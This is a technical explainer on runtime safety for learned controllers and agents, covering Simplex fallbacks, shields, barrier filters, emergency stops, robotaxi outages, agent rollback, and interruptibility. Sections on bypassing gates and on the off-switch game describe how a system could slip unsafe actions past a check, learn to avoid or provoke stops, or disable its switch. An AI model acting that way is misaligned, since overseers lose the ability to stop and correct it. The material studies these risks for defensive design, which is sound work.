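Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised for a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of states the secondary controller can handle, even while the normal controller is flying it.

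### When the car has to switch

The decision module can't wait until the gap is 18.75 m, because the learned controller keeps control until the switch takes effect. Suppose this takes 0.3 seconds, including the wait for the next check and the response of the brakes. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout that time. The car then travels

15 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 4.59 m

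and reaches 15.6 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 15.6² ÷ 12 = 20.28 m, so the car needs about 24.9 m in total. In general, the switching distance is

D = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² ÷ (2b) + e,

where T is the delay, a the largest acceleration the learned controller can command, b the braking deceleration and e the largest error in the measured gap. With an error of up to 1 m, the car has to switch at 25.9 m.

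| Delay before the fallback acts | Switching distance at 15 m/s, with a 1 m sensing error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 21.8 m |
| 0.3 s | 25.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 30.1 m |
| 1.0 s | 41.1 m |

A longer delay makes the car more cautious even when the learned controller drives perfectly. Suppose the learned controller detects the van from far away and plans to stop 2 m short of it, braking at 3 m/s². It would start braking 39.5 m from the van. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the fallback never intervenes. With a delay of one second, the fallback takes over at 41.1 m, before the planned braking begins.

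If obstacles become visible only at 30 m, a half-second delay is already too long, because the car would need 30.1 m to stop. The decision module would have to slow the car down even on an empty road, in case a van was just out of sight.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two systems of this kind. Both use a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, and the decision module and the fallback run in the other, the only one that controls the motors.

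One system balances a pole on a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and their rates of change, and the recoverable set is an ellipsoid:

xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a matrix that the engineers calculate in advance. The value of xᵀPx is near 0 when the pole is almost upright and still, and it reaches 1 at the edge of the set. A safety task checks it every 2 ms and switches to a conventional controller when the state leaves the ellipsoid. The task also checks that the network is still delivering new commands, so it works as a watchdog too. In one test, a push disturbed the pole and the network brought it close to instability. The conventional controller took over and steadied it.

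The time for data to reach the network and a command to return ranged from 0.29 to 3.98 ms in 10,000 measurements. The control task runs every 4 ms, so the slowest command arrived with about 0.02 ms to spare.

Unlike the car's switching distance, the pendulum's safety task makes no allowance for delay. It checks the current state instead of the predicted next one, so a single bad command could carry the pole from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the fallback can't recover. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They omitted it because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated recovery from many points on the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback succeeded every time, but they note that sampling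 can't give an absolute guarantee.

The other system is a rover that drives along a corridor. Its decision module uses lidar to divide the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the decision module ordered a stop within the 100 ms lidar period. In a simulated cyber-attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more, but the zones limited its speed and it completed the course.

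Nesti and colleagues validated the front zones at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. The side zones therefore rely on the network keeping to its normal limit of 1 m/s, even though they are supposed to guard against the network.

### Returning control to the learned controller

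If the decision module returns control too early, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Suppose the fallback takes over at 15 m/s and 25.9 m from the van. After braking for a tenth of a second, the car is 24.4 m away and travelling at 14.4 m/s. The switching distance at that speed is only 24.2 m, so the module could return control at once. If the learned controller then accelerated, the brakes would go on and off several times a second. The car would still stop in time, but the ride would be rough and following drivers might not know how to react.

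The pendulum system avoids this with two thresholds. The fallback takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and keeps control until the value falls below 0.1. Because xᵀPx grows with the square of the deviation, the pole's deviation has to shrink to about a third of what it was when the fallback took over.

Switching can also make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. Suppose each of two steering controllers first lets the car's offset from the lane centre grow by half, then reduces it to half the original value. Starting from 0.4 m, either controller alone would take the offset to 0.6 m and then 0.2 m. But if the decision module switches after every increase, the offset grows to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.35 m. A minimum time between switches prevents this by letting each controller finish its correction.

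*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses such minimum times in a design with several fallbacks. A single ellipsoid usually covers only part of a controller's recoverable set, so the decision module switches earlier than necessary. Calculating the exact set while the machine is moving would allow later switching but might not finish in time. Jäger and colleagues therefore calculate recoverable sets for many conditions in advance, and the decision module combines those that apply to the current situation. It can also choose the fallback that recovers fastest.

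The design was tested on a path-following robot with a learned controller that imitates recorded driving, and it reportedly remained safe when faults were injected. The decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which is about 150 times the average but still less than a tenth of the control period.

### Shields

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely, even if only one of its commands is dangerous. A shield blocks individual actions instead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, generate a shield from a rule in temporal logic. The shield can list the safe actions for the learned controller before each decision, or check the controller's choice and replace it only if it would break the rule. A shield can therefore also protect a system that is still learning by trial and error.

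To construct a shield, a program treats the controller and its environment as opponents in a game. According to *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), a state is safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps it in safe states whatever the environment does. The program finds these states as follows:

1. Let W contain every state that doesn't already break the rule.
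2. Remove each state in which every action could lead out of W.
3. Repeat step 2 until W stops changing.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another state in W.

For example, suppose a car drives along a row of cells towards another vehicle. At each step, it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 and then moves forward by that many cells. The other vehicle either stays where it is or moves forward one cell, and the car must never reach it. If the car has a speed of 3, the shield allows these actions:

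| Gap in cells | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | None; the car may be unable to avoid a crash |
| 4 to 6 | Brake |
| 7 to 10 | Brake or keep speed |
| 11 or more | Any |

If a car keeps its speed at a gap of 6, the gap shrinks to 3, where even continuous braking would be too late if the other vehicle stays still. The shield therefore blocks that action at 6, while a crash can still be avoided. For a rule that depends on earlier events, such as "don't accelerate for three steps after an alarm", the program stores the relevant history in the state. This increases the number of states, as does each new physical quantity, so shields suit problems with few distinct situations.

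### Control barrier functions

Speed and distance vary continuously, and a filter based on a control barrier function can make small changes to them. Engineers define a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter then chooses the command u that is closest to the learned controller's proposal u_L:

minimise (u − u_L)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small. At the edge of the set, h can't fall at all, so the machine stays inside. The constant γ determines how soon the filter intervenes.

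For the car, h can be the spare distance after full braking, d − v² ÷ 12. The condition then limits the acceleration to

u ≤ 6 × (γh ÷ v − 1).

The table shows the effect at 15 m/s with γ = 2 per second.

| Gap to the van | Spare distance h | Highest allowed acceleration | Result if the learned controller proposes +2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.25 m | +3 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 25 m | 6.25 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
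| 20 m | 1.25 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

If the learned controller proposes braking at 4 m/s² when the gap is 25 m, the filter leaves the command unchanged. This simple version ignores delay and sensing error, so a real car would need a larger margin in h.

The filter can also be left with no permitted command. If worn tyres limit braking to 5 m/s², the car can't produce the 6 m/s² that the condition requires at the edge of the set. Jäger and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of such filters. For many machines, the optimisation is simple enough to solve quickly, but for others the solving time is hard to predict. Small fluctuations near the edge can also turn the condition on and off repeatedly, which makes the commands jerky and wears out the brakes or motors.

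Some designs avoid sudden changes by blending the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. But the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, weighting them equally sends the car into the post.

### Synergistic Simplex

Like runtime monitors, the decision module, the shield and the barrier filter fail together with the learned detector if they rely on it for the gap to the van. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector, which uses lidar and conventional geometry. The designers derived a condition under which it always detects an obstacle. At distance x, the obstacle's height y must satisfy

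y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

This condition also limits the car's speed. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 m, the detector would be certain to find a 0.4 m high pallet only if it was within 15 m. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a sensing error of 1 m, the car could then drive at no more than about 10.7 m/s on a road where such pallets might lie.

Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop for any nearby obstacle that the learned system has missed, even one in the next lane. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, reduce these unnecessary stops in two ways. The safety layer uses the learned system's lane detection, so it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes. It also tells the learned planner about the missed obstacle and asks for a new plan before it intervenes:

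1. If the proposed action passes the safety check, the car carries it out.
2. Otherwise, the safety layer sends its constraints to the planner, which proposes another action.
3. If the new action passes the same check, the car carries it out.
4. If it fails, the safety layer brakes.

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in CARLA, with ten runs per setting. They made the learned system ignore a parked obstacle in every run.

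| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: completed routes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The improvement from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be due to chance. The ten runs without a collision are much weaker evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence. The argument for safety therefore depends mainly on the proof.

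The learned driving model in CARLA can't accept constraints, so the researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator, nuPlan. There the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car entered the braking zone.

The proof assumes that obstacles are stationary, sensors work and lane detection is correct. It also requires lane detection and obstacle detection to be independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. This is weaker than statistical independence. In the CARLA tests, the same neural network produces both outputs, and low sun could cause errors in both at once.

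If the lane detector wrongly places a van in the next lane, Synergistic Simplex may only release the accelerator, whereas Perception Simplex would brake. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from both systems' guarantees, but under their formula it affects the probability of a crash. Suppose a lane fault alone has a 20% chance of causing a crash, a missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing one in a car without a safety layer, and a lane fault has a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer. When both faults occur, the probability of a crash is 20% with Perception Simplex, 40% with Synergistic Simplex and 60% without a safety layer.

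### Repeated proposals

A planner that can try again after a rejection creates another problem. Suppose a gate tests each proposed action and wrongly admits 5% of unsafe ones. If the planner makes ten unsafe proposals and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

After 50 proposals, it is 0.92. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the planner isn't hostile. Many planners normally generate several candidates or retry after a rejection.

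If the gate has a 5% chance of error on each proposal, its chance of at least one error in ten proposals depends on how the errors are related. That chance stays at 5% if the gate always errs on all ten or none, and rises to 50% if it never errs on more than one. An engineer who knows only the 5% figure can't tell which case applies.

Wan and colleagues recommend that the gate calculate the whole set of allowed actions before it considers any proposal. Suppose the car measures a gap of 27 m, and the true gap is at least 26 m with 95% confidence. The gate calculates the highest acceleration that is safe at 26 m and allows everything up to that limit. If the true gap is at least 26 m, every allowed action is safe. If it is smaller, some allowed actions may be unsafe, and a planner that makes many proposals may find one. But the gap is smaller in at most 5% of cases, however many proposals the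 planner makes.

In the worst case over all possible planners, the probability of carrying out an unsafe action provably equals the probability that the allowed set contains one. An action is unsafe if it might break the safety rule or leave the fallback unable to recover. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the planner without repeating the safety argument, as long as the gate and the fallback stay the same. A worse planner makes the fallback intervene more often, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

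The 95% has to apply to all the relevant measurements together. If the gate uses 13 independent measurements, each with its own 95% interval, all 13 intervals contain the true values only about 51% of the time.

The risk also adds up over time. If αₜ limits the probability of an unsafe allowed set at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the design of the fallback, then

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + η.

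A gate that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. To keep their combined risk below 1 in 1,000 per hour, each decision can have a risk of at most about 3 in 100 million. Engineers can avoid adding up so many separate risks if their estimate of the car's state has a high probability of staying within its stated limits for the whole hour.

The paper is a preprint marked as a draft, with proofs but no experiments. The proofs cover Simplex, barrier filters and shields as special cases, but engineers still have to supply the fallback, the set of safe actions and reliable limits on measurement error.

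### When two situations look alike

Even a perfect calculation can't help a gate whose sensors don't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Suppose the road is either clear or blocked by a van hidden in low sun. Continuing at 15 m/s is safe on the clear road but not on the blocked one. Wan and colleagues use three quantities:

- α is the highest acceptable probability that the gate allows an unsafe action when the road is blocked.
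- β is the probability that it refuses to let the car continue when the road is clear, so its usefulness is 1 − β.
- δ measures how different the sensor data are in the two situations, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap.

On the blocked road, the gate lets the car continue with probability at most α. The data on the clear road are so similar that this probability can rise by at most δ. Therefore 1 − β ≤ α + δ, or

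α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If δ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the gate's usefulness can't exceed 0.11, so it must prevent the car from continuing normally on at least 89% of clear roads. This limit applies to every gate and has the same form as the one for novelty detectors.

Better sensors can raise the limit on usefulness. If a radar raises δ to 0.95, the limit rises to 0.96. More data from the same camera may help if each frame contains some information about the van, but if the sun hides the van equally well in every frame, δ stays at zero.

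Engineers can also avoid having to distinguish the two situations by restricting the car to roads where a van can't be hidden, or by choosing an action that is safe in both. If any hidden van is at least 15 m away, the car can continue at 10 m/s, because its switching distance at that speed is about 13.5 m. If no ordinary action is safe in both situations, the gate has to hand control to the fallback.

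### Ways around the gate

A gate protects the car only if every command passes through it. One of Sha's requirements, which he calls protection, is that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches to it. If the learned controller can write directly to the motor or overwrite the fallback's memory, even a correct switching rule may have no effect, so Nesti and colleagues isolated the two parts with a hypervisor. Their design then depends on the hypervisor. Dividing the rover's processor cores, network connections and ports between the two virtual machines also took considerable effort.

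The gate's own rules can also create a bypass. If the gate skips its check whenever the planner reports at least 99% confidence, a planner that always reports such confidence is never checked. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's account of its own system, makes the related argument that a learned model's confidence can't replace an independent check, because the model may be confidently wrong about conditions it has never encountered. The gate can safely use the planner's suggestions to remove actions from the allowed set, but not to add any.

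Wan and colleagues' theory covers a single gate. If a car has separate gates for steering and braking, one could approve a sharp turn that is safe only if the car slows down, while the other approves a command to keep its speed. To prevent this, a single gate would have to check both commands together.

### When the fallback can't succeed

All these methods assume that the car starts in a recoverable state and that the fallback can keep it in one. If a van pulls out of a side road 12 m ahead, a car at 15 m/s is already outside the recoverable set, and no switching rule can prevent the collision. Engineers have to assume that such events won't happen or make the car drive slowly enough to allow for them. If the brakes fail, the fallback fails too, whichever controller was driving.

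The fallback also has to work when the learned component fails for a reason that could affect both. Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex as a practical complement when engineers can't verify a complete learned system, and they suggest setting its thresholds using failures found in testing. Those thresholds cover only the kinds of failure that testers have seen.

A successful fallback may still prevent the machine from doing its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing methods focus on whether the vehicle avoids collisions, stays on the road and can perform a manoeuvre. They don't check whether it can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A delivery robot might avoid every obstacle by taking detours until its battery is too low to reach the customer.

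## Stopping a system safely and keeping it willing to stop

A fallback controller often has only one job, which is to bring the machine to a stop. People also need to be able to order a stop themselves. In both cases, three requirements have to hold:

- The stop signal arrives, even if the main software has hung.
- The system then reaches a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm.
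- If the system learns from experience, it doesn't come to avoid stops, or to provoke them for some advantage.

A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A car may obey a stop command instantly but come to rest in the fast lane. A robot that always stops safely may still learn to avoid places where people press its stop button.

### Emergency-stop circuits

A learned controller that has hung will never carry out a stop command that it has to process itself. An emergency stop therefore needs a path to the motors or brakes that is independent of the main software. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from an ABB industrial robot's manual, describes dedicated safety inputs for this purpose. In the most abrupt kind of stop, the robot cuts power directly in the drive units that feed its motors.

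Standards for industrial machines define three categories of stop. The descriptions below follow Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of robot arms.

| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once; each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path | A fault in the safety-related part of the control system |
| 1 | The arm slows down along its path, then power goes off | The emergency-stop button on the same company's robots |
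| 2 | The arm slows down and stands still with the power on | A person walks through a light curtain |

The fastest stop isn't always the safest. The trade magazine Control Design gives the example of a cold mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension. Cutting the power leaves the sheet under tension, and it may break, so the drives should keep working a little longer to reduce the tension first. Engineers can limit this dependence on the drives with a timer that cuts the power after, say, half a second, whether or not the machine has stopped.

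An emergency stop begins with a single human action. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that the standards treat it as a complementary measure because it doesn't keep people away from the danger. If an arm moves at 1 m/s and the operator needs a second to reach the button, the arm travels a metre before the stop begins.

### Machines that cannot freeze

A robot arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once its brakes hold it still. Other machines need power or steering until they have stopped. The EU's machinery regulation requires that a driver can still steer while the machine stops if the supply to the power steering fails. It also requires that lifting machines don't drop their loads when the power fails.

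An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of freezing. A stop button that cut the power to a drone hovering at 50 m would send it into the ground about 3 seconds later at roughly 31 m/s. An airliner has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its safe state is on the ground, possibly hours away, and something must control it until it lands.

The fallback therefore has to be much more reliable in an aircraft than in a car. Suppose a fallback controller fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The probability that it fails during the car's 2.5-second stop from 15 m/s is about 7 in 100 million. The probability that it fails during a two-hour diversion to an airport is about 2 in 10,000, almost 3,000 times as high.

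### The minimal-risk manoeuvre

A car can stop almost anywhere, but some places are much more dangerous than others. When an automated car can't continue its trip, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which should bring it to a stop with as little danger as the situation allows. The car at 15 m/s might have these options:

| Manoeuvre | Time to standstill | What still has to work | Remaining danger |
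|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 6 m/s² in its lane | 2.5 s | Brakes | Following traffic has little warning |
| Brake at 2 m/s² in its lane | 7.5 s | Brakes, steering and lane detection | The car blocks the lane |
| Drive to a lay-by 300 m ahead | About 24 s | Brakes, steering, lane and obstacle detection | Little, if the car gets there |

The safest place to stop takes the longest to reach, and reaching it depends on the most components. If the obstacle detector has failed, driving on for 24 seconds may be more dangerous than stopping in the lane. The choice also depends on the road. Suppose the car stops beyond a bend on a fast road, where a driver approaching at 25 m/s (90 km/h) first sees it from 60 m away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 90 m to stop, and so hits the car at about 68 km/h.

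### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

This danger arose in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on the roads. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger pressed the SOS button after the promised help failed to arrive within five minutes. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (The Standard) cites local reports that some people remained inside for almost two hours. Police reported no injuries.

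The cause is disputed. The police mentioned only a system malfunction. Two articles give more specific explanations, and in both the stop itself created the hazard. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, states that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal-risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It adds that several following vehicles ran into them. AutoSpies' *200 Chinese Robtaxis Cause Mass Chaos By Going Offline At Once* repeats an unnamed source's claim that Baidu's engineers had sent a command to stop and collect data.

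*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations after the incident and resumed them in July. The column on 凤凰网 also describes a mandatory national standard, completed in June and awaiting approval. The standard would require a car that loses its connection or remote assistance to respond reasonably using only its own systems.

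Waymo's cars had caused a similar problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for a confirmation check. Waymo said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, and it promised a software update.

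Requesting help is reasonable for one car, but it works badly if hundreds of cars need help at once. Suppose 800 cars each send a request every ten minutes, and 20 employees can each answer two a minute. The fleet sends 80 requests a minute and receives 40 answers. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one has to wait ten minutes for an answer. The power cut also affected mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that after an earthquake or during a fire, hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency services.

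If engineers assessed only one car at a time in the safety case, they would count a stopped car as safe. They also have to consider what happens when every car in the fleet stops for the same reason.

### Stopping between two dependent actions

Software agents can also stop in a bad place. Suppose an agent has to move $100 between accounts:

1. Withdraw $100 from account A.
2. Deposit $100 in account B.

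If an operator stops the agent after step 1, the money has left A but hasn't reached B, so the agent is idle but not in a safe state.

If one bank holds both accounts in the same database, it can make the transfer atomic, so either both steps take effect or neither does, even if the system is stopped. But an atomic step can delay the stop, just as a network that can't be pre-empted delays an urgent task. If the longest atomic step takes three seconds, the stop may take that long too.

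Two separate banks usually can't combine a withdrawal and a deposit into one atomic step. The agent can instead save checkpoints that record the steps it has finished. After a restart, it reads that the withdrawal is complete and continues with the deposit. But if the operator stops the agent after the withdrawal and before it saves the checkpoint, it would withdraw the money again when it restarts.

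*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a remote action may have taken place even if the agent receives an error, because the bank may have made the withdrawal before the connection broke. The agent can safely resend a request if each request has a unique number and the bank remembers the numbers and ignores repeats. The agent can't provide this protection alone, since its own records don't show what the bank did.

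The other common remedy is a compensating action, such as paying the $100 back into A. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the classic version, the saga, which divides a long task into small atomic transactions and pairs each with an operation that reverses its effects. If the task stops partway, the program runs these operations in reverse order.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this idea to agents built on language models and records each step's inputs, outputs and dependencies so that the step can be compensated for later. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to choose the compensating operations and their inputs, which the model may get wrong. Compensation also has to continue after the agent stops, so a separate program should be able to perform it.

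Compensation can't always restore the original situation. The owner of account B may already have spent the money. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a holiday booking in which the agent can cancel the flight for a refund and the hotel for a fee, but can't take back a confirmation email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last kind.

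Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, makes reservations immediately but holds back the email until the whole booking can go ahead. If the flight fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. The researchers tested it on 30 simulated shop tasks using GPT-4.1, with a 30% chance that each tool call would fail. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicate or unfinished effects, compared with 0–7% for most alternatives. Restarting from checkpoints did about as well, at 53%.

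Atomix had a clearer advantage for actions that nobody can undo. In another test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not go out and released all 500 valid ones. This works only if someone has classified the action correctly and every call passes through Atomix. Such protection still appears to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes.

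### Interrupting a reasoning model

Even if the agent's past actions are in order, the model has to respond sensibly to an interruption. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Their main experiments used three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, on mathematics and programming problems. They recorded the model's full reasoning for each problem, then cut it off at points between 10% and 90% of its length and did one of three things:

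- They ended the reasoning and required an answer. Later cuts generally gave more accurate answers. After early cuts on hard problems, however, the models often continued to reason inside the answer, which became up to ten times as long as usual.
- They asked the model to answer faster. On hard problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%, mostly because the models sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost at once.
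- They corrected a detail of the problem. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. For cuts at 30%, about 80% of the errors occurred because the model doubted the correction and continued with the old information.

A system with a deadline therefore can't rely on telling the model to finish. The surrounding software has to stop the model from generating tokens when time runs out, and have a safe action ready if there is no usable answer.

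Wu and colleagues reduced the doubt by adding a statement, in the model's own voice, that it had verified the correction. This worked fully on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only partly on competition mathematics and programming. A model that trusts every such statement might also accept a false correction from someone not authorized to give one.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents that were using websites. In 165 tasks, such as finding a route on a map, they first gave the agent an incomplete or mistaken request. They sent the missing information after 60% of the steps the agent would have taken to carry out that request. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed 55% of the tasks, and Mistral-Large-3, the weakest, completed about 22%. Without the message, both completed less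 than 15%.

Partway through one failed run, the user changed the starting point of a journey. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old address in the form, so it reported the wrong travel time. An agent that resumes after a stop can also be left with outdated information.

The 55% figure doesn't measure how much the interruption hurt performance. The main comparison is with agents that never received the extra information, rather than agents that had it from the start, so some of the failures may be due to hard tasks. Both studies test how well a model uses an interruption, but not whether it would try to avoid one.

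### How a stop can bias learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards, so a stop that prevents the system from earning a reward can change what it learns. Suppose a warehouse robot chooses between two actions. Staying inside earns 6 points. Going out to the yard earns nothing at first, but the robot can then load a lorry for 10 points or return for none, so going out is the better choice. Suppose an operator then interrupts half of the visits to the yard and makes the robot return.

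Two standard methods learn different things from these interruptions. Both store a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step, they compare it with a target:

Q-learning: target = r + γ × the largest Q(s′, b) over all actions b

Sarsa: target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the robot actually takes there, and γ determines how much later rewards count. The method then moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target. With γ = 1 and no random exploration, the robot learns these values for going outside:

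| Method | Value of going outside | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | Stay inside |
| Q-learning | Larger of 10 and 0 = 10 | Go outside |

Sarsa includes the forced returns in its average, so the robot learns to avoid the place where the operator interrupts it. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the yard, even on visits when the robot wasn't free to take it. Sarsa's bias could also go the other way. If the robot sometimes chose badly and the operator always corrected it, Sarsa would overvalue places where help was likely.

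### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) turned this observation into a definition, which *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi et al., 2017) summarises. An interruption temporarily replaces the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with another, such as "return to the warehouse". A system is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns a policy that would earn the most reward without further interruptions.

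θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect when the operator calls for one. It has to approach 1 so that the system eventually obeys almost every time. But if θ were 1 from the start, the robot might never load a lorry and never discover the 10 points.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the system can always return to any state, and the size of its updates shrinks at a suitable rate. It also has to keep trying every action in every state, while the share of random actions falls towards zero. One schedule that allows this sets θ to 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state and the probability of a random action to 1/√n. The chance of a random action without an interruption is then

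1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n.

The sum of 1/n over all visits has no limit, so the system never stops exploring, but it takes only about ten exploratory actions in the first 10,000 visits.

Ordinary Sarsa fails even under these conditions because its target contains the action that the interruption forced. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to the target, which instead uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, as if there had been no interruption. The robot still carries out the forced action. In the example, the policy's action is loading the lorry, so the value of going outside becomes 10.

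The definition covers only interruptions that change which action the system takes without changing what that action leads to. If the operator finishes loading the lorry after each stop and the robot gets the points, the stop has become part of the robot's environment, and even a robot that uses Q-learning could learn to provoke it.

### Several learning systems

When several systems learn together, interrupting one can bias what another learns. Suppose lifting a table takes two robots. Robot A earns 10 points if both lift, none if it lifts alone, and 6 if it does another job. An operator stops robot B half the time. Lifting is then worth an average of 5 points to A, so A learns to do the other job even though nobody interrupted A.

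El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a different definition for such cases. Under dynamic safe interruptibility, interruptions must not prevent the systems from exploring or change how they update their values. They give conditions under which systems that observe one another's actions satisfy this definition. If robot A observed B's actions, it could store separate values for lifting with B and lifting alone, and B's stops would not distort either value.

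The same conditions aren't enough if A observes only its own action and reward. A also needs a signal when someone interrupts B, so that it can discard those experiences. From the remaining ones, A learns the correct value of 10 for lifting. In practice, the signal between the robots has to be reliable, because a lost message would reintroduce the bias.

### The off-switch game

A system that plans ahead might resist a stop without ever having experienced one, because it can't complete its task once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine when such a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot is considering an action whose value U to a human it doesn't know exactly. It has three options:

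- act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch
- switch itself off, which has a value of 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off

The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human. A rational human who knows U allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. This is never lower than the expected value of either of the other two options.

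Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human prevents the action when U is −10. But if the robot is certain that U is +10, both options are worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting.

The result depends on the human making good decisions. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good and q the probability that the human decides wrongly. With stakes of +10 and −10, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10q. If the robot would otherwise act, it prefers to wait only when

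q < 1 − p.

The robot waits for the human only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own chance of error. A robot that is 60% confident waits if the human errs less than 40% of the time. At 95% confidence, that limit falls to 5%.

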